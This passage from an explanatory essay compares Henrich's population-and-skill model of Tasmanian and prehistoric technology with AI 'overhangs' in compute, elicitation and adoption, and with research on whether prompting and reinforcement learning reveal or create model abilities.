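If α/β is 7, N* is e^6.423, or about 616. At that level of difficulty, only about one learner in 1,100 surpasses the master. The chance that a generation produces at least one such learner is 9% in a pool of 100, 43% in a pool of 616, and 99% in a pool of 5,000.

| Difficulty of the skill, α/β | Learners needed to keep it |
|---|---|
| 4 | 31 |
| 5 | 83 |
| 6 | 227 |
| 7 | 616 |
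| 8 | 1,674 |
| 9 | 4,550 |

Each one-unit step in difficulty multiplies the number of learners needed by about 2.7, so a large increase in population allows only a modest increase in the difficulty of the skills people can keep. If the end of the ice age tripled the number of people who learned from one another, they could have moved from skills of difficulty 7 to 8.1. N counts everyone who learns from the same pool of experts, not just the members of one band or tribe, so regular visits between bands can make it much larger.

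### Tasmania

Henrich built the model to explain the history of Tasmania. People walked there from Australia about 34,000 years ago, over land that the sea later flooded, between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had only about 24 kinds of tool. Aboriginal Australians on the mainland had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several kinds of net.

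The Tasmanians' ancestors had made bone tools, but these became rarer and then disappeared about 3,500 years ago. At Rocky Cape, there were three stone tools for every bone tool 7,000 years ago and fifteen for every one 3,000 years later. Fish bones had disappeared from the island's sites a little before bone tools did, although some archaeologists think the bones came from the stomachs of seals and that the Tasmanians had never fished. Over the same period, stone tools slowly improved.

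The model can produce both trends at once. If β is 1 and the rising sea cuts the pool of learners from 4,000 to 1,000, a skill of difficulty 8 goes from improving by 0.87 a generation to declining by 0.52. A skill of difficulty 5 keeps improving, but more slowly. Henrich puts the real Tasmanian pool at around 800, which would be enough to sustain skills up to a difficulty of about 7.3.

Other researchers have suggested that Tasmanians gave up bone tools, fishing and warm clothing because these were no longer worth the effort in their climate. Henrich responds by comparing them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America, who also lived on seals, birds and shellfish on a cold, windy coast but had bows, harpoons, fishing nets and sewn clothes. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, and they stayed in touch with larger groups to the north. A cold coast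 alone is therefore unlikely to explain the Tasmanian toolkit, though the two places differed in many ways.

*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) disputes that the Tasmanians lost anything complex. Bone points are the only artefact they are known to have stopped making, and making one only requires breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. Later Tasmanians wove baskets, built waterproof shelters and made seaworthy bark canoes, all of which are harder to make. Henrich, however, describes the canoes as crude rafts.

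The objection is strong, because the model predicts that the hardest skills are lost first. Much of Henrich's list consists of things that the Tasmanians either lost or never had, and never having had the boomerang is not evidence of decline. *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, deferred discussion of Tasmania to a separate paper. The island remains a good example of people living for thousands of years without tools that their neighbours found useful, whether or not a shortage of learners was the reason.

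### Who copies whom

The model also depends on whom people learn from. Vaesen and colleagues point to studies of small-scale societies in which children learn mainly from their parents. In their simulations, the link between population size and skill disappears if everyone copies a parent or the most common behaviour, and it holds only for some population sizes if people copy at random. They add that a group which loses its best craftsmen could practise more to compensate.

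In 2004, Henrich had considered what happens if learners copy the best person only a share p of the time and their parents otherwise. He found that skill changes more slowly but N* stays the same. However, his formula assumes that children lose nothing, on average, when they copy their parents. If they instead lose as much as any other learner, and skill is as widely spread as before, the loss applies to everyone but the gain only to the share p, and N* becomes e^((α/β − ε)/p). With α/β at 7 and p at one half, N* rises from 616 to about 379,000. The real figure would be lower, because families would drift apart in skill and the best would stand out more. Even so, the share of learning that comes from parents could matter far more than Henrich's calculation suggests.

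Henrich and colleagues reply that the studies of parents actually show learning in two stages, in which children first learn what their parents know and later turn to someone more successful if they see the chance. The Aka, foragers in central Africa, learn from great hunters and respected healers, for example. They also list later models, with quite different assumptions, that still link skill to population size or to contact between groups. These models are good evidence that the link does not depend on one formula, but they do not show how large the effect was in any real population.

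### Numbers and the appearance of modern behaviour

Powell, Shennan and Thomas (2009), in *Late Pleistocene Demography and the Appearance of Modern Human Behavior*, used two-stage learning to explain why modern behaviour appeared at different times in different regions. They simulated many groups linked by migration. Groups kept more skill when they lived more densely or exchanged more people, and skilled and unskilled groups could coexist for a long time. They then estimated past populations from the DNA of living people. By their estimates, Europe, the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa had each reached about the same density when modern behaviour appeared there.

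On this account, no gene has to appear and disappear, because the same people make beads when enough of them are in contact and stop when too few are. But the historical test relies on population estimates, and newer estimates do not agree with it. Vaesen and colleagues cite a study of many genes which estimated that Africa's population was shrinking between 90,000 and 75,000 years ago, when modern behaviour was appearing there, and that Europe's was at a low point when modern behaviour appeared in Europe. Henrich and colleagues object that all such estimates confuse the size of a population with how far it was divided into separate groups. This is a fair criticism of the newer estimates, but it also weakens confidence in the older ones, even though Powell and colleagues used those only for regions where they thought people had mixed well.

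Recent societies should be easier to study, since researchers can count both people and tools. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that compared population size with at least one other possible cause of complex technology. Two found that larger populations had more complex tools, one among 10 fishing and farming groups in Oceania and the other among 45 food-producing groups from several continents. The other six found no such effect, and in four of those only environmental risk mattered. Both positive results come from people who already produced food, so they are a poor guide to ice-age foragers.

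Henrich and colleagues respond that a census of one language group leaves out the neighbours its members learn from, so these studies may greatly understate N. They prefer laboratory experiments, in which the researcher controls who can learn from whom. Several of these found that larger or better-connected groups kept more skill, though some later experiments did not. The complaint about the census figures is justified, but it also creates a problem for the theory, because if researchers cannot measure the relevant N among living foragers, they have little hope of measuring it for the people of 50,000 years ago.

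### Was farming a hard skill?

A shortage of learners could have delayed farming only if farming was hard to learn. Planting seeds is easy, and the people at Ohalo II may have done it 23,000 years ago with no more learners than other ice-age foragers had. Living from crops is harder, because a family has to know when to sow, how much seed to keep back, how to store grain without it rotting, and what to eat when the harvest fails. Nobody has measured α and β for any of these skills, so we cannot use the model to work out whether farming needs 50 learners or 5,000.

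Climate could also have acted through knowledge. Better land after the ice age could have supported more people and brought them into closer contact, allowing them to retain more difficult skills. Several continents would then have passed the threshold at about the same time, without any change in the brain. However, Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger suggest in *Cultural Innovations and Demographic Change* that western Eurasia may have held moderate populations with advanced tools during the ice age, because the frozen northeast of the continent served as a refuge for the animals they hunted. If population size were all that mattered, we might expect some of those people to have come closer to farming than they did.

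### Where the latent ability could have been

"The capacity was already there" can refer to the capacity of a newborn, an adult or a whole band, and the evidence for each is different. If Renfrew is right, a newborn from 60,000 years ago raised in a farming village today would grow up to farm as well as her neighbours. An adult brought from the same period would know a lot about plants but nothing about cultivating fields. A whole band would know more than any one member, and would bring its own rules about sharing.

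| Where the ability might have been | What would demonstrate it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| In each adult | Adults who live by crops as soon as conditions allow | None from the ice age |
| In a population with its culture | A band that soon lives by farming, using only what its members already know | Small-scale planting at Ohalo II, at most |
| In the capacity to learn | A child of foragers who farms after growing up among farmers | Strong for people since the dispersal from Africa, uncertain before it |

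The claim that people already had the capacity to learn to farm is by far the best supported. It is also the least demanding, since people could have had that capacity before discovering what they needed to know. Whether a population, with its culture, could already farm depends on whether its members knew enough and lacked only a longer growing season, or still needed generations of trial and error.

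Archaeologists can seldom tell whether people without farms had never thought of cultivation, had invented it and then forgotten it, or knew how to do it but preferred wild foods, because the absence of farms looks the same in all three cases. Henrich's model makes this harder still, because clever people in a population below the critical size can invent a skill repeatedly, and each time it dies out before it becomes common enough to leave a trace.

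The possible causes also changed together. When the ice age ended, plants grew better, populations could rise, groups could meet more often and settled life became easier, all within a few thousand years. The effects of genes are also hard to isolate, because culture has been changing the conditions under which genes evolve. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, an essay written for a debate about AI, estimates that this has gone on for about ten thousand generations. A trait that sets people apart today may therefore be a result of their culture rather than what made it possible. The best evidence would come from a place where only one factor changed, such as a region where the number of people in contact rose sharply while the climate stayed the same. Finding one would require much better population estimates than the ones Powell, Vaesen and their colleagues disagree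 about.

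## Three kinds of AI overhang: computing power, elicitation and adoption

AI researchers can often change a single factor and test a model again, whereas archaeologists cannot rerun the end of the ice age. But people who write about unused AI ability use "overhang" for three different gaps, which makes it easy to support a claim about one gap with evidence about another.

| Overhang | What is already there | What is missing | How to measure the gap |
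|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Hardware | Better algorithms, or the money to use more of the hardware | Computing power available, divided by what the best method needs |
| Elicitation | A trained model | The right prompt, tools, scaffold or inference budget | Score under the best elicitation known, minus the score in a given setting |
| Adoption | A model in a product people can buy | Users with a reason, the know-how and permission to use it | Tasks people could usefully hand over, minus tasks they do hand over |

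Only the elicitation overhang is a latent capability in the sense defined earlier, because it alone involves the same system doing badly in one setting and well in another. A computing power overhang can exist before anyone has built the AI, and an adoption overhang can exist when the model's abilities are already evident to everyone who has used it.

### Hardware waiting for software

The hardware sense of "overhang" came first. In 2010 Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman gave a talk about what would happen if computers became fast enough for human-level AI before anyone knew how to program it. Sandberg summarised the talk in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is the obstacle, the first such AI will need nearly all the computing power its developers can afford, leaving little for extra copies. If software is the obstacle, hardware keeps getting cheaper while researchers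 look for the missing ideas. Once researchers find those ideas, they can immediately run many copies of the AI, or faster and larger versions.

If the price of computing halves every two years and the software for human-level AI arrives 20 years after the hardware was good enough, its developers can run about 1,000 copies for what one would have cost at the start. Sandberg and Shulman therefore expected human-level AI to arrive gradually if it came early and suddenly if it came late. Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014), in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, called the cheap hardware already available when the software arrives a "computing overhang". They thought the copies could soon outnumber people, and might run thousands or millions of times faster than human minds.

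*Computing Overhang*, on the online forum LessWrong, uses the term differently, to mean that new algorithms can use existing computers far more efficiently than the old ones did. Computers solved a standard production-planning problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Better hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of 43,000. If the 2003 algorithms had worked as well on 1988 machines, those machines could have solved the problem 43,000 times faster than they did. Nobody in 1988 could have measured that overhang, because without the better algorithms they couldn't have known how inefficient the old ones were.

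Bostrom also used the idea in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects that the idea requires researchers to "leave money on the table", since anyone with a promising AI would already be running it on about as much hardware as they could get. Members of an online reading group raised the same objection in *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics*, and considered the reply that weaker systems may be unable to use any of the extra hardware until some new idea lets them. But then the spare hardware explains only the size of the change, because the new idea is what makes it sudden.

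The objection is convincing for idle hardware, and developers of language models have indeed spent more on computing power as their models improved. It is less convincing for hardware that is used inefficiently, because developers cannot avoid inefficiencies they have not discovered.

Some people have argued for developing AI as fast as possible to prevent an overhang. They reason that if the most capable systems always need a large share of the world's computers, no breakthrough can suddenly release a backlog of unused computing power. *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, from If Anyone Builds It, rejects this as suicidal because researchers are too far from knowing how to make such systems safe. The argument for racing also deals only with idle hardware. A new algorithm that did the same work with a hundredth of the computing power would free 99% of a data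 centre that had been running at full capacity.

### Models that can do more than they show

Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, applied the word to the models themselves. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023, he wrote that neither the company nor its partners knew everything the model could do. In *Import AI 438*, published in December 2025, he described a contest between AI agents and ten security professionals to find weaknesses in a university's computer network. A scaffold the researchers built for the task did much better than existing ones, and Clark concluded that today's systems are "under-elicited and more powerful than they appear".

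Three of the existing agents found nothing. Two refused the task, and one got stuck early because its scaffold followed a rigid plan. An agent that refuses rarely attempts the task, but this is no evidence about how often its attempts would succeed.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, called the removal of such limits "unhobbling" in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, a June 2024 essay in *Situational Awareness*. He treated it as a source of progress alongside computing power and better algorithms, and expected it to turn chatbots into agents that could work like remote colleagues. His examples include tools and scaffolds, but also further training on human feedback, which changes the weights, so some of the capabilities he called latent may be new.

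Once someone has fixed the two settings, the elicitation gap is the difference between their scores. In the bookkeeping example, it is 81 minus 22, or 59 points. But 81 is only the best result the tester has managed so far, so the real gap may be larger. The gap also varies between tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that the usual compute budgets leave a lot of performance unrealised on difficult mathematics and hacking tests, but much less on health questions and software engineering. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capability that omits how the tester elicited it is really a claim about "a testing configuration".

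### Compute-equivalent gain

A gap of 59 points in bookkeeping is hard to compare with a gap of 10 points in mathematics. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) proposed a common unit, the compute-equivalent gain, which expresses an improvement as the amount of extra training that would have the same effect.

To calculate the compute-equivalent gain from an enhancement, such as a web browser, researchers measure a model's score with and without it. They then estimate the computing power needed to train a model that reaches the higher score without the enhancement. The gain is C′/C, where C′ is that estimate and C is the computing power used to train the original model.

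The team used scores from other papers and ran no experiments of its own. In one of those papers, researchers trained a small model called Toolformer to use a calculator, a search engine and a few other tools. It beat the much larger GPT-3 on questions about facts, arithmetic and dates. Training took about 1.5 × 10²² calculations for Toolformer and about 3.1 × 10²³ for GPT-3, so the gain was more than 20. Toolformer could use a translation system but did not get noticeably better at translation, so the gain there was about 1.

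| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training | Running cost, as a multiple of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on three kinds of question, none in translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| A few solved examples in the prompt | Over 26 on one set of language tests, about 2 on two others | None | 5 to 50 |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | About 9 on some tests, less on many others | None | 10 |
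| A second model that picks the best of 100 answers | Over 26 in mathematics | 0.05% | 200 |
| Further training on human instructions and preferences | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language tests | 0.3% | 1 |

When no larger model happens to match the enhanced score, the team assumes that each multiplication of training compute by the same factor adds the same number of points. The gain is then

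C′/C = R^(G/D)

where G is the number of points the enhancement adds, and D is the number of points that separate two ordinary models, one of them trained with R times as much computing power as the other. In one mathematics test, an enhancement added 8 points, while 200 times as much training had added 20. The gain was therefore 200^(8/20), or about 8.

The result depends heavily on how much extra training helps. Suppose a bookkeeping model trained with ten times the computing power finds 37 errors in the first setting, compared with the original model's 22. The 59 points from the better setting are then equivalent to 10^(59/15), or about 8,600 times as much training. If the larger model finds 52 errors instead, the equivalent falls to about 93 times as much, even though the spreadsheet and the larger budget helped equally in both cases. Davidson and colleagues warn that a high gain may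 just mean that extra training does little for that test. Their method gave a figure of 1.2 million for one combination of techniques in mathematics, and they considered some of these estimates implausibly high.

The measure also doesn't work when a model cannot do the task without help. For example, researchers have connected GPT-4 to laboratory robots that make chemicals. A program that only produces text could not make chemicals by itself, however much it was trained.

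These figures come from early models, mostly from 2020 to 2023, so they do not show how much today's models would gain. The team already found smaller gains from step-by-step prompting in newer models, and developers have since built many of these methods into training. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that a model trained as a coding agent, with rewards for planning, running and debugging code over many steps, no longer needs much of the scaffolding that earlier models needed. If so, the elicitation gap shrinks because ordinary settings bring out more of what the model can do.

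The compute-equivalent gain also measures more than latent ability. Toolformer and the models trained on human instructions had their weights changed, and choosing the best of 100 answers required a second model. The low cost of these methods matters whether or not the ability was latent. Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at about $50 million. Further training would cost $500,000 at 1% of that and $5,000 at 0.01%, which means far more people can afford to improve a leading model than to train one.

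### What users leave unused

In January 2026 OpenAI published two definitions of an adoption overhang. *Ending the Capability Overhang* defines it as the gap between what AI tools can do and how typical users use them. *AI for self empowerment* defines it as the gap between what AI can do and the value that people, businesses and countries get from it. The two gaps can differ a great deal, because someone who asks one question a year about a worrying medical symptom makes little use of the tool but may get a lot of value from it.

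OpenAI measures use in reasoning tokens, the text a model produces while it works towards an answer. Among ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who all pay the same price, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as many as the median user. The difference per message is almost threefold, so if both figures describe the same people, the heavy users also send more than twice as many messages. The average OpenAI employee uses 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber. Among active users of the business version, 19% had never tried data analysis, 14% had never tried reasoning and 12% had never tried search.

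OpenAI admits that token use is an imperfect proxy, because it does not measure the most that the tools can do. The ratio compares users with one another and leaves out the model's ability. It would stay at seven if everyone doubled their use, or if OpenAI released a far better model and nobody changed their habits, although the better model would leave much more capability unused. If the heaviest users stopped using the tools, the supposed overhang would shrink.

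People who use more tokens do not necessarily get more done. A model usually reasons for longer about harder questions, so a lawyer with a complicated contract will use more tokens than someone converting a recipe to metric. Both may get everything they need. A more efficient model could also give the same answers with half the tokens.

A better measure would start from tasks. OpenAI's GDPval test contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, and the company reports that leading models could complete about 70% of them to an industry expert's standard. Researchers could compare that figure with the share of similar tasks that people in those occupations give to a model. They would still have to subtract the tasks for which checking the result takes longer than doing the work.

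The German technology news site heise made several of these objections at the time. Its article *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* points out that OpenAI would profit from the increased use it recommends, that it cannot see how much people use rival models, and that its figures do not show that heavier use makes anyone more productive. Some of the 19% who never used data analysis may have no data to analyse. OpenAI does cite a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time, but people whose work suits AI would probably do both. OpenAI's commercial interest does not make its figures wrong, but it is a good reason to ask why the company chose tokens, which it sells, as the measure.

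### Is the user or the product at fault?

The technology analyst Benedict Evans accepts that most people use ChatGPT very little. In *How will OpenAI compete?* (2026), he notes that only 5% of its users pay, and that 80% sent fewer than 1,000 messages in 2025, or under three a day. But he thinks people talk of a capability gap to avoid admitting that the product doesn't clearly fit what users want. A better model may be no more useful to someone who cannot think of anything to ask today, and a chat window may be the wrong product for them.

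Low use fits OpenAI's explanation as well as his. People may send few messages because they have not learned what the model can do, or because it does nothing they need. A trial could test this by offering the same model to similar people, either in a different product or with training, and measuring which change increases use.

The management scholar Ethan Mollick emphasizes the role of users more. In *The Overhang*, Mollick (2026) wrote in September that people barely use the capabilities of existing models and often do not understand them. He had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra turn *Zork*, a text-only adventure game from 1977, into a 3D game. He also asked Anthropic's Fable 5.1 to reconstruct the novelist Umberto Eco's library from a dozen videos, photographs of the bookcases and two catalogues. The model placed about 5,000 identified books among 27,000 shelf slots and marked each one as certain,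 a guess or unknown.

Mollick also asked GPT-6 Astra for a trailer for his forthcoming book. He did not know it could operate Blender, a complicated 3D modelling program, until it used Blender to make the trailer. The model already had the tools it needed, so he only had to ask. Together, these projects used a fraction of the tokens his subscription allows, which is another reason not to measure unused capability in tokens.

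These examples are good evidence that the models can do such work, but weaker evidence of a large adoption gap, because few people need a 3D model of a novelist's library. Mollick also chose subjects he knew well, so he could notice mistakes and ask for a second version. He argues that most people fail to bring expertise, broad knowledge, taste and initiative to AI. Clark had given a similar list nine months earlier: curiosity, time, affordable access, and the skill to turn a vague interest into a task. If they are right, better products will close only part of the adoption gap.

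### How the gaps can move apart

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. According to the technology analyst Thompson (2026) in *Frontier Overhangs*, changes to Claude Code, Anthropic's scaffold for programming, did more to make the model useful than the model itself did. The new agents were so capable and used so many tokens that Thompson thought the industry needed all the computing power it was building. Their token use left less hardware idle. Programmers who used the improved scaffold also got more out of the model, which narrowed their elicitation gap. But the adoption gap could widen, because the tools had improved faster than most people changed their habits.

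Suppose a firm has 100 jobs that an agent might do. Before an update, the agent can manage 30 of them with the standard scaffold and 50 with the best one known, and the firm gives it 20. After the update, it can manage 75 with the standard scaffold and 80 with the best, but the firm gives it only 25. The elicitation gap of the standard scaffold has fallen from 20 jobs to 5, while the adoption gap has grown from 10 to 50, even though the firm uses AI more. For someone who still pastes code into a chat window, and can get only 30 of the jobs done that way both before and after the update, the elicitation gap has grown from 20 to 50.

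### Matching the gaps to the farming accounts

Computing power without good software is like fertile land whose inhabitants do not know how to farm it. Eastern North America had about 7,000 years of Holocene climate before anyone there domesticated a crop. It fits this comparison if people lacked the necessary skills during that time, as Henrich's model allows.

The elicitation gap is closest to Richerson and colleagues' climate explanation, with a stable climate corresponding to the spreadsheet. But even the fastest farmers needed about 4,000 years to take advantage of the better climate, whereas a model can use a spreadsheet on its next run.

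Accounts that explain farming by rewards and social rules fit the adoption gap better. An employee whose firm forbids connecting an AI agent to its accounts is in much the same position as the two Batek men who planted rice among people who shared every harvest. Evans's users, who cannot think of anything to ask, are more like the Californians who kept gathering acorns, perhaps because wild food already gave them a good living.

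## Prompts and further training: whether they reveal or create ability

In 2022 researchers found that language models solved far more arithmetic problems when the prompt led them to write out their working. The models' weights stayed the same, so the ability was latent. Developers now get the same benefit by training, which changes the weights, so it is much harder to tell whether the models already had the ability.

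### "Let's think step by step"

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, began each prompt with eight solved problems that included the steps leading to the answer. Solved examples in a prompt usually give only the answer. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, adding the steps raised the score of Google's PaLM model from 17.9% to 56.9%, and that of OpenAI's Codex from 19.7% to 63.1%.

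*Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) showed that a prompt can improve a model's results without any worked examples. With only "Let's think step by step" added before the answer, a version of GPT-3 went from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of multi-step word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. These gains cannot have come from a method taught by examples, as they might have with eight worked solutions. The added sentence also contains no arithmetic, so it cannot have supplied the answers.

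Wei and colleagues also tested why writing out the working helps. They had a Google model called LaMDA write a row of dots before its answer, which gave it extra tokens but no reasoning. It scored 6.4% on GSM8K, about the same as the 6.5% it got with ordinary examples. Writing the working after the answer gave 6.1%, and writing it first gave 14.3%. The model therefore had to write the steps before the answer to benefit from them. The smallest PaLM model scored slightly lower with the worked examples (4.1%) than without them (4.9%), so the examples helped only models that could already use them.

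Small changes in a prompt's wording make a large difference to a model's performance. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) reports that "Let's think" alone gave 57.5% on MultiArith, while a longer sentence found by an automatic search gave 82.0%. When Wei and colleagues tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items, two of the researchers could not write a prompt that worked, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. Without the third researcher's prompt, the team would have had good reason to conclude that the model could not reverse a list.

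Few people need such sentences now, because developers train models to write out their reasoning unprompted. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists OpenAI's o1, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi k1.5 among the systems that made this approach central from 2024 onwards. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), these models learn the reasoning steps through training instead of relying on an external procedure to draw them out.

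### Training on checked answers

The method is reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own attempts, so nobody has to show it a worked solution. The model tries each problem several times, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. The program then adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely and failed ones less likely.

The starting point is often a base model, which has only learned to continue text. Reinforcement learning might make it do reliably what it already did occasionally, or it might build an ability that the base model lacked. One way to find out is to give the base model many attempts at each problem. If p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

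pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt (p = 0.01), it has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256 = 1 − 0.99^256 ≈ 0.92). With p at 0.001, pass@256 falls to 23%.

Because researchers average pass@k over a whole set of problems, training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a base model solves each of 100 problems 1% of the time. Its pass@1 is 1% and its pass@256 is 92%. After training, it always solves 40 of the problems and never solves the other 60, so both figures are 40%.

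Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found a milder version of this pattern. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others.

| Updates to the weights | Solved on one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
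| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training nearly tripled the single-attempt score, but the model could solve about 43 fewer problems over repeated attempts than before. On AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 at least once and a trained version solved 19, all of them among the 23. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, and that the base model sets the upper limit on what the trained model can solve.

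The team's figures give stronger support to the claim that base models catch up with trained models than to the claim that they pull ahead. The team compared six training algorithms. On the 821 problems, three of the six trained models matched or slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts, and all six did on an easier test. Trained models fell clearly behind the base model when they were trained for longer.

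### Guessing and checking

A success among hundreds of attempts can be luck, as it would be for UNIFORM, the model that picks every token at random. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have a 64% chance of including the right one.

Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had correctly answered 25 such questions, and for 24 of them at least one attempt contained sound reasoning. On AIME, the same was true of five out of six questions, leaving aside one unclear case. They found the same pattern in programming, where passing a full set of tests by luck is nearly impossible.

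*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion by counting an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are correct. By that measure, a trained model with 32 billion weights stayed ahead of its base model at every number of attempts up to 1,024. The hand-checked samples show that the base model can reason soundly about some hard problems, but they are too small to show how much of its lead over many attempts, when only answers are scored, comes from guesses.

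Even a soundly reasoned solution is of little use if nobody can identify it. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 1% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time. In 256 attempts it will give the right answer two or three times and the wrong one about 51 times, so choosing the most common answer would fail. Pass@k assumes a checker that recognises the right answer, and a benchmark has one only because someone already knows the answer. A programmer with a good set of tests can also check answers to new problems, but a doctor choosing among 256 diagnoses has no such checker. If getting the right answer depends largely on the checker, the ability belongs to the model and checker together.

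*Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) answers part of this objection. It describes a way of sampling answers from a base model that favours text to which the model itself assigns high probability. The method needs more computing power but no training or outside checker, and a single answer from it was about as good as one from a model trained by reinforcement learning. This is stronger evidence of latent ability than a high pass@256, because the method finds the good answer using the model's own probabilities.

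### Problems the base model did not solve

*ProRL*, a 2025 paper described by Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, argued that with long enough reinforcement learning, a model can solve some problems that its base model fails even with extensive sampling. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), which shares several authors with *ProRL*, counted the questions that models gained or lost the ability to answer through training, and found more losses than gains. These results are compatible, since a model can gain some problems while losing more.

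A problem that a base model never solved may be one it solves rarely. *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) describes an image model that had to arrange two objects as the prompt asked, such as placing one to the left of the other. On 31 of these prompts, it failed all 32 attempts. After training, it got them right 93% of the time. But a model with a 1% chance of success per attempt would fail 32 times in a row 72% of the time. When the untrained model drew both objects, it arranged them correctly in 5% of cases, so it already had some of the skill. *KARL* (2026), a study of models that search for information, also reports that training led to solutions for questions the starting model had not solved, although the team had left those questions out of the training.

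Abdulsalam and colleagues ran a much stricter test, using a small artificial task in which they could check every step. They trained a model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters by fixed rules, such as shortening "dff" to "b". They then asked it to reduce long strings to a single letter within 256 tokens. For the harder strings, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens, so the model needed shortcuts that combined several rules. On the 32 hardest problems, the base model failed all 1,024 attempts at each. After reinforcement learning, it solved problems of this kind within 16 attempts. For example, it had learned to turn "bae" directly into "a", which combines two rules.

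The experiment was repeated with Qwen3-4B, an ordinary language model, on simplifying logic circuits. After training, the model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 out of 40 circuits at each of four levels of difficulty within 16 attempts. Before training, it rarely solved any of them in 1,024 attempts. The trained model also used one type of shortcut that its training had never required, and used it correctly in seven of nine circuits.

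Training certainly added a way to do the same work in fewer tokens, using shortcuts that appear to be new, but the model may already have been able to solve the problems. The starting version solved 39 of the 40 circuits that fitted within its token limit. With a higher limit, it might have solved many of the harder ones slowly, one step at a time.

Training can also uncover behaviour that is too rare for a test to find. In the experiments by Yue and colleagues, each update used eight attempts at each of 128 problems, so 450 updates involved about 460,000 attempts. A method that works once in 100,000 attempts would turn up four or five times in that run, but a test with 1,024 attempts at one problem would miss it 99% of the time. Once training has rewarded the method on one problem, the model may start using it on others.

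### The starting point decides

Much of the 2026 work suggests that the two sides were studying models in different states. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a billion-weight model and saved copies along the way. When they applied reinforcement learning directly to these copies, GSM8K scores rose for both one attempt and 32. When they first trained the copies on written solutions, as developers commonly do, reinforcement learning raised the single-attempt score but slightly lowered the score for 32. They conclude that the earlier training on solutions limits what a model explores, not reinforcement learning itself.

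That can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning directly to base models in their mathematics experiments, and the base models still caught up. The number of attempts may explain part of the difference. Bansal and colleagues stopped at 32, while the base models Yue and colleagues tested often needed dozens or hundreds to catch up. Bansal and colleagues also gave their base models eight solved examples in the prompt, while Yue and colleagues gave none. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), a report on a newer base model, notes that the quality and length of such examples can substantially change a base model's reasoning score. The supposed upper limit therefore depends on how well someone elicits the base model's abilities.

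*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports the clearest experiment on starting points. Three small models learned two operations on five-digit strings. One moves the first digit to the end, and the other adds 3 to the first digit, keeping only the last digit of the sum. Applied in that order, they turn 48213 into 82134 and then into 12134. Qu tested whether reinforcement learning could teach the models to carry out sequences of two to four operations. The table gives the share of single attempts that succeeded before and after that training.

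| What the model had learned beforehand | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both operations, never in combination | 0% → 0% | 0% → 48% | 0% → 0% |
| Both operations, and 100 examples of combinations | 6% → 45% | 55% → 98% | 5% → 31% |
| One operation, and 100 examples of combinations | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |

Two of the models could do each operation almost perfectly but learned nothing about combining them, because they never produced a correct sequence for the training to reward. Gemma did learn something about this, and Qu later found that it had solved six of 2,000 problems during practice, which gave the training something to reinforce. Foragers who could sow, store grain and keep back seed, but had never done all three in the right order, would have been in a similar position to the two models that failed.

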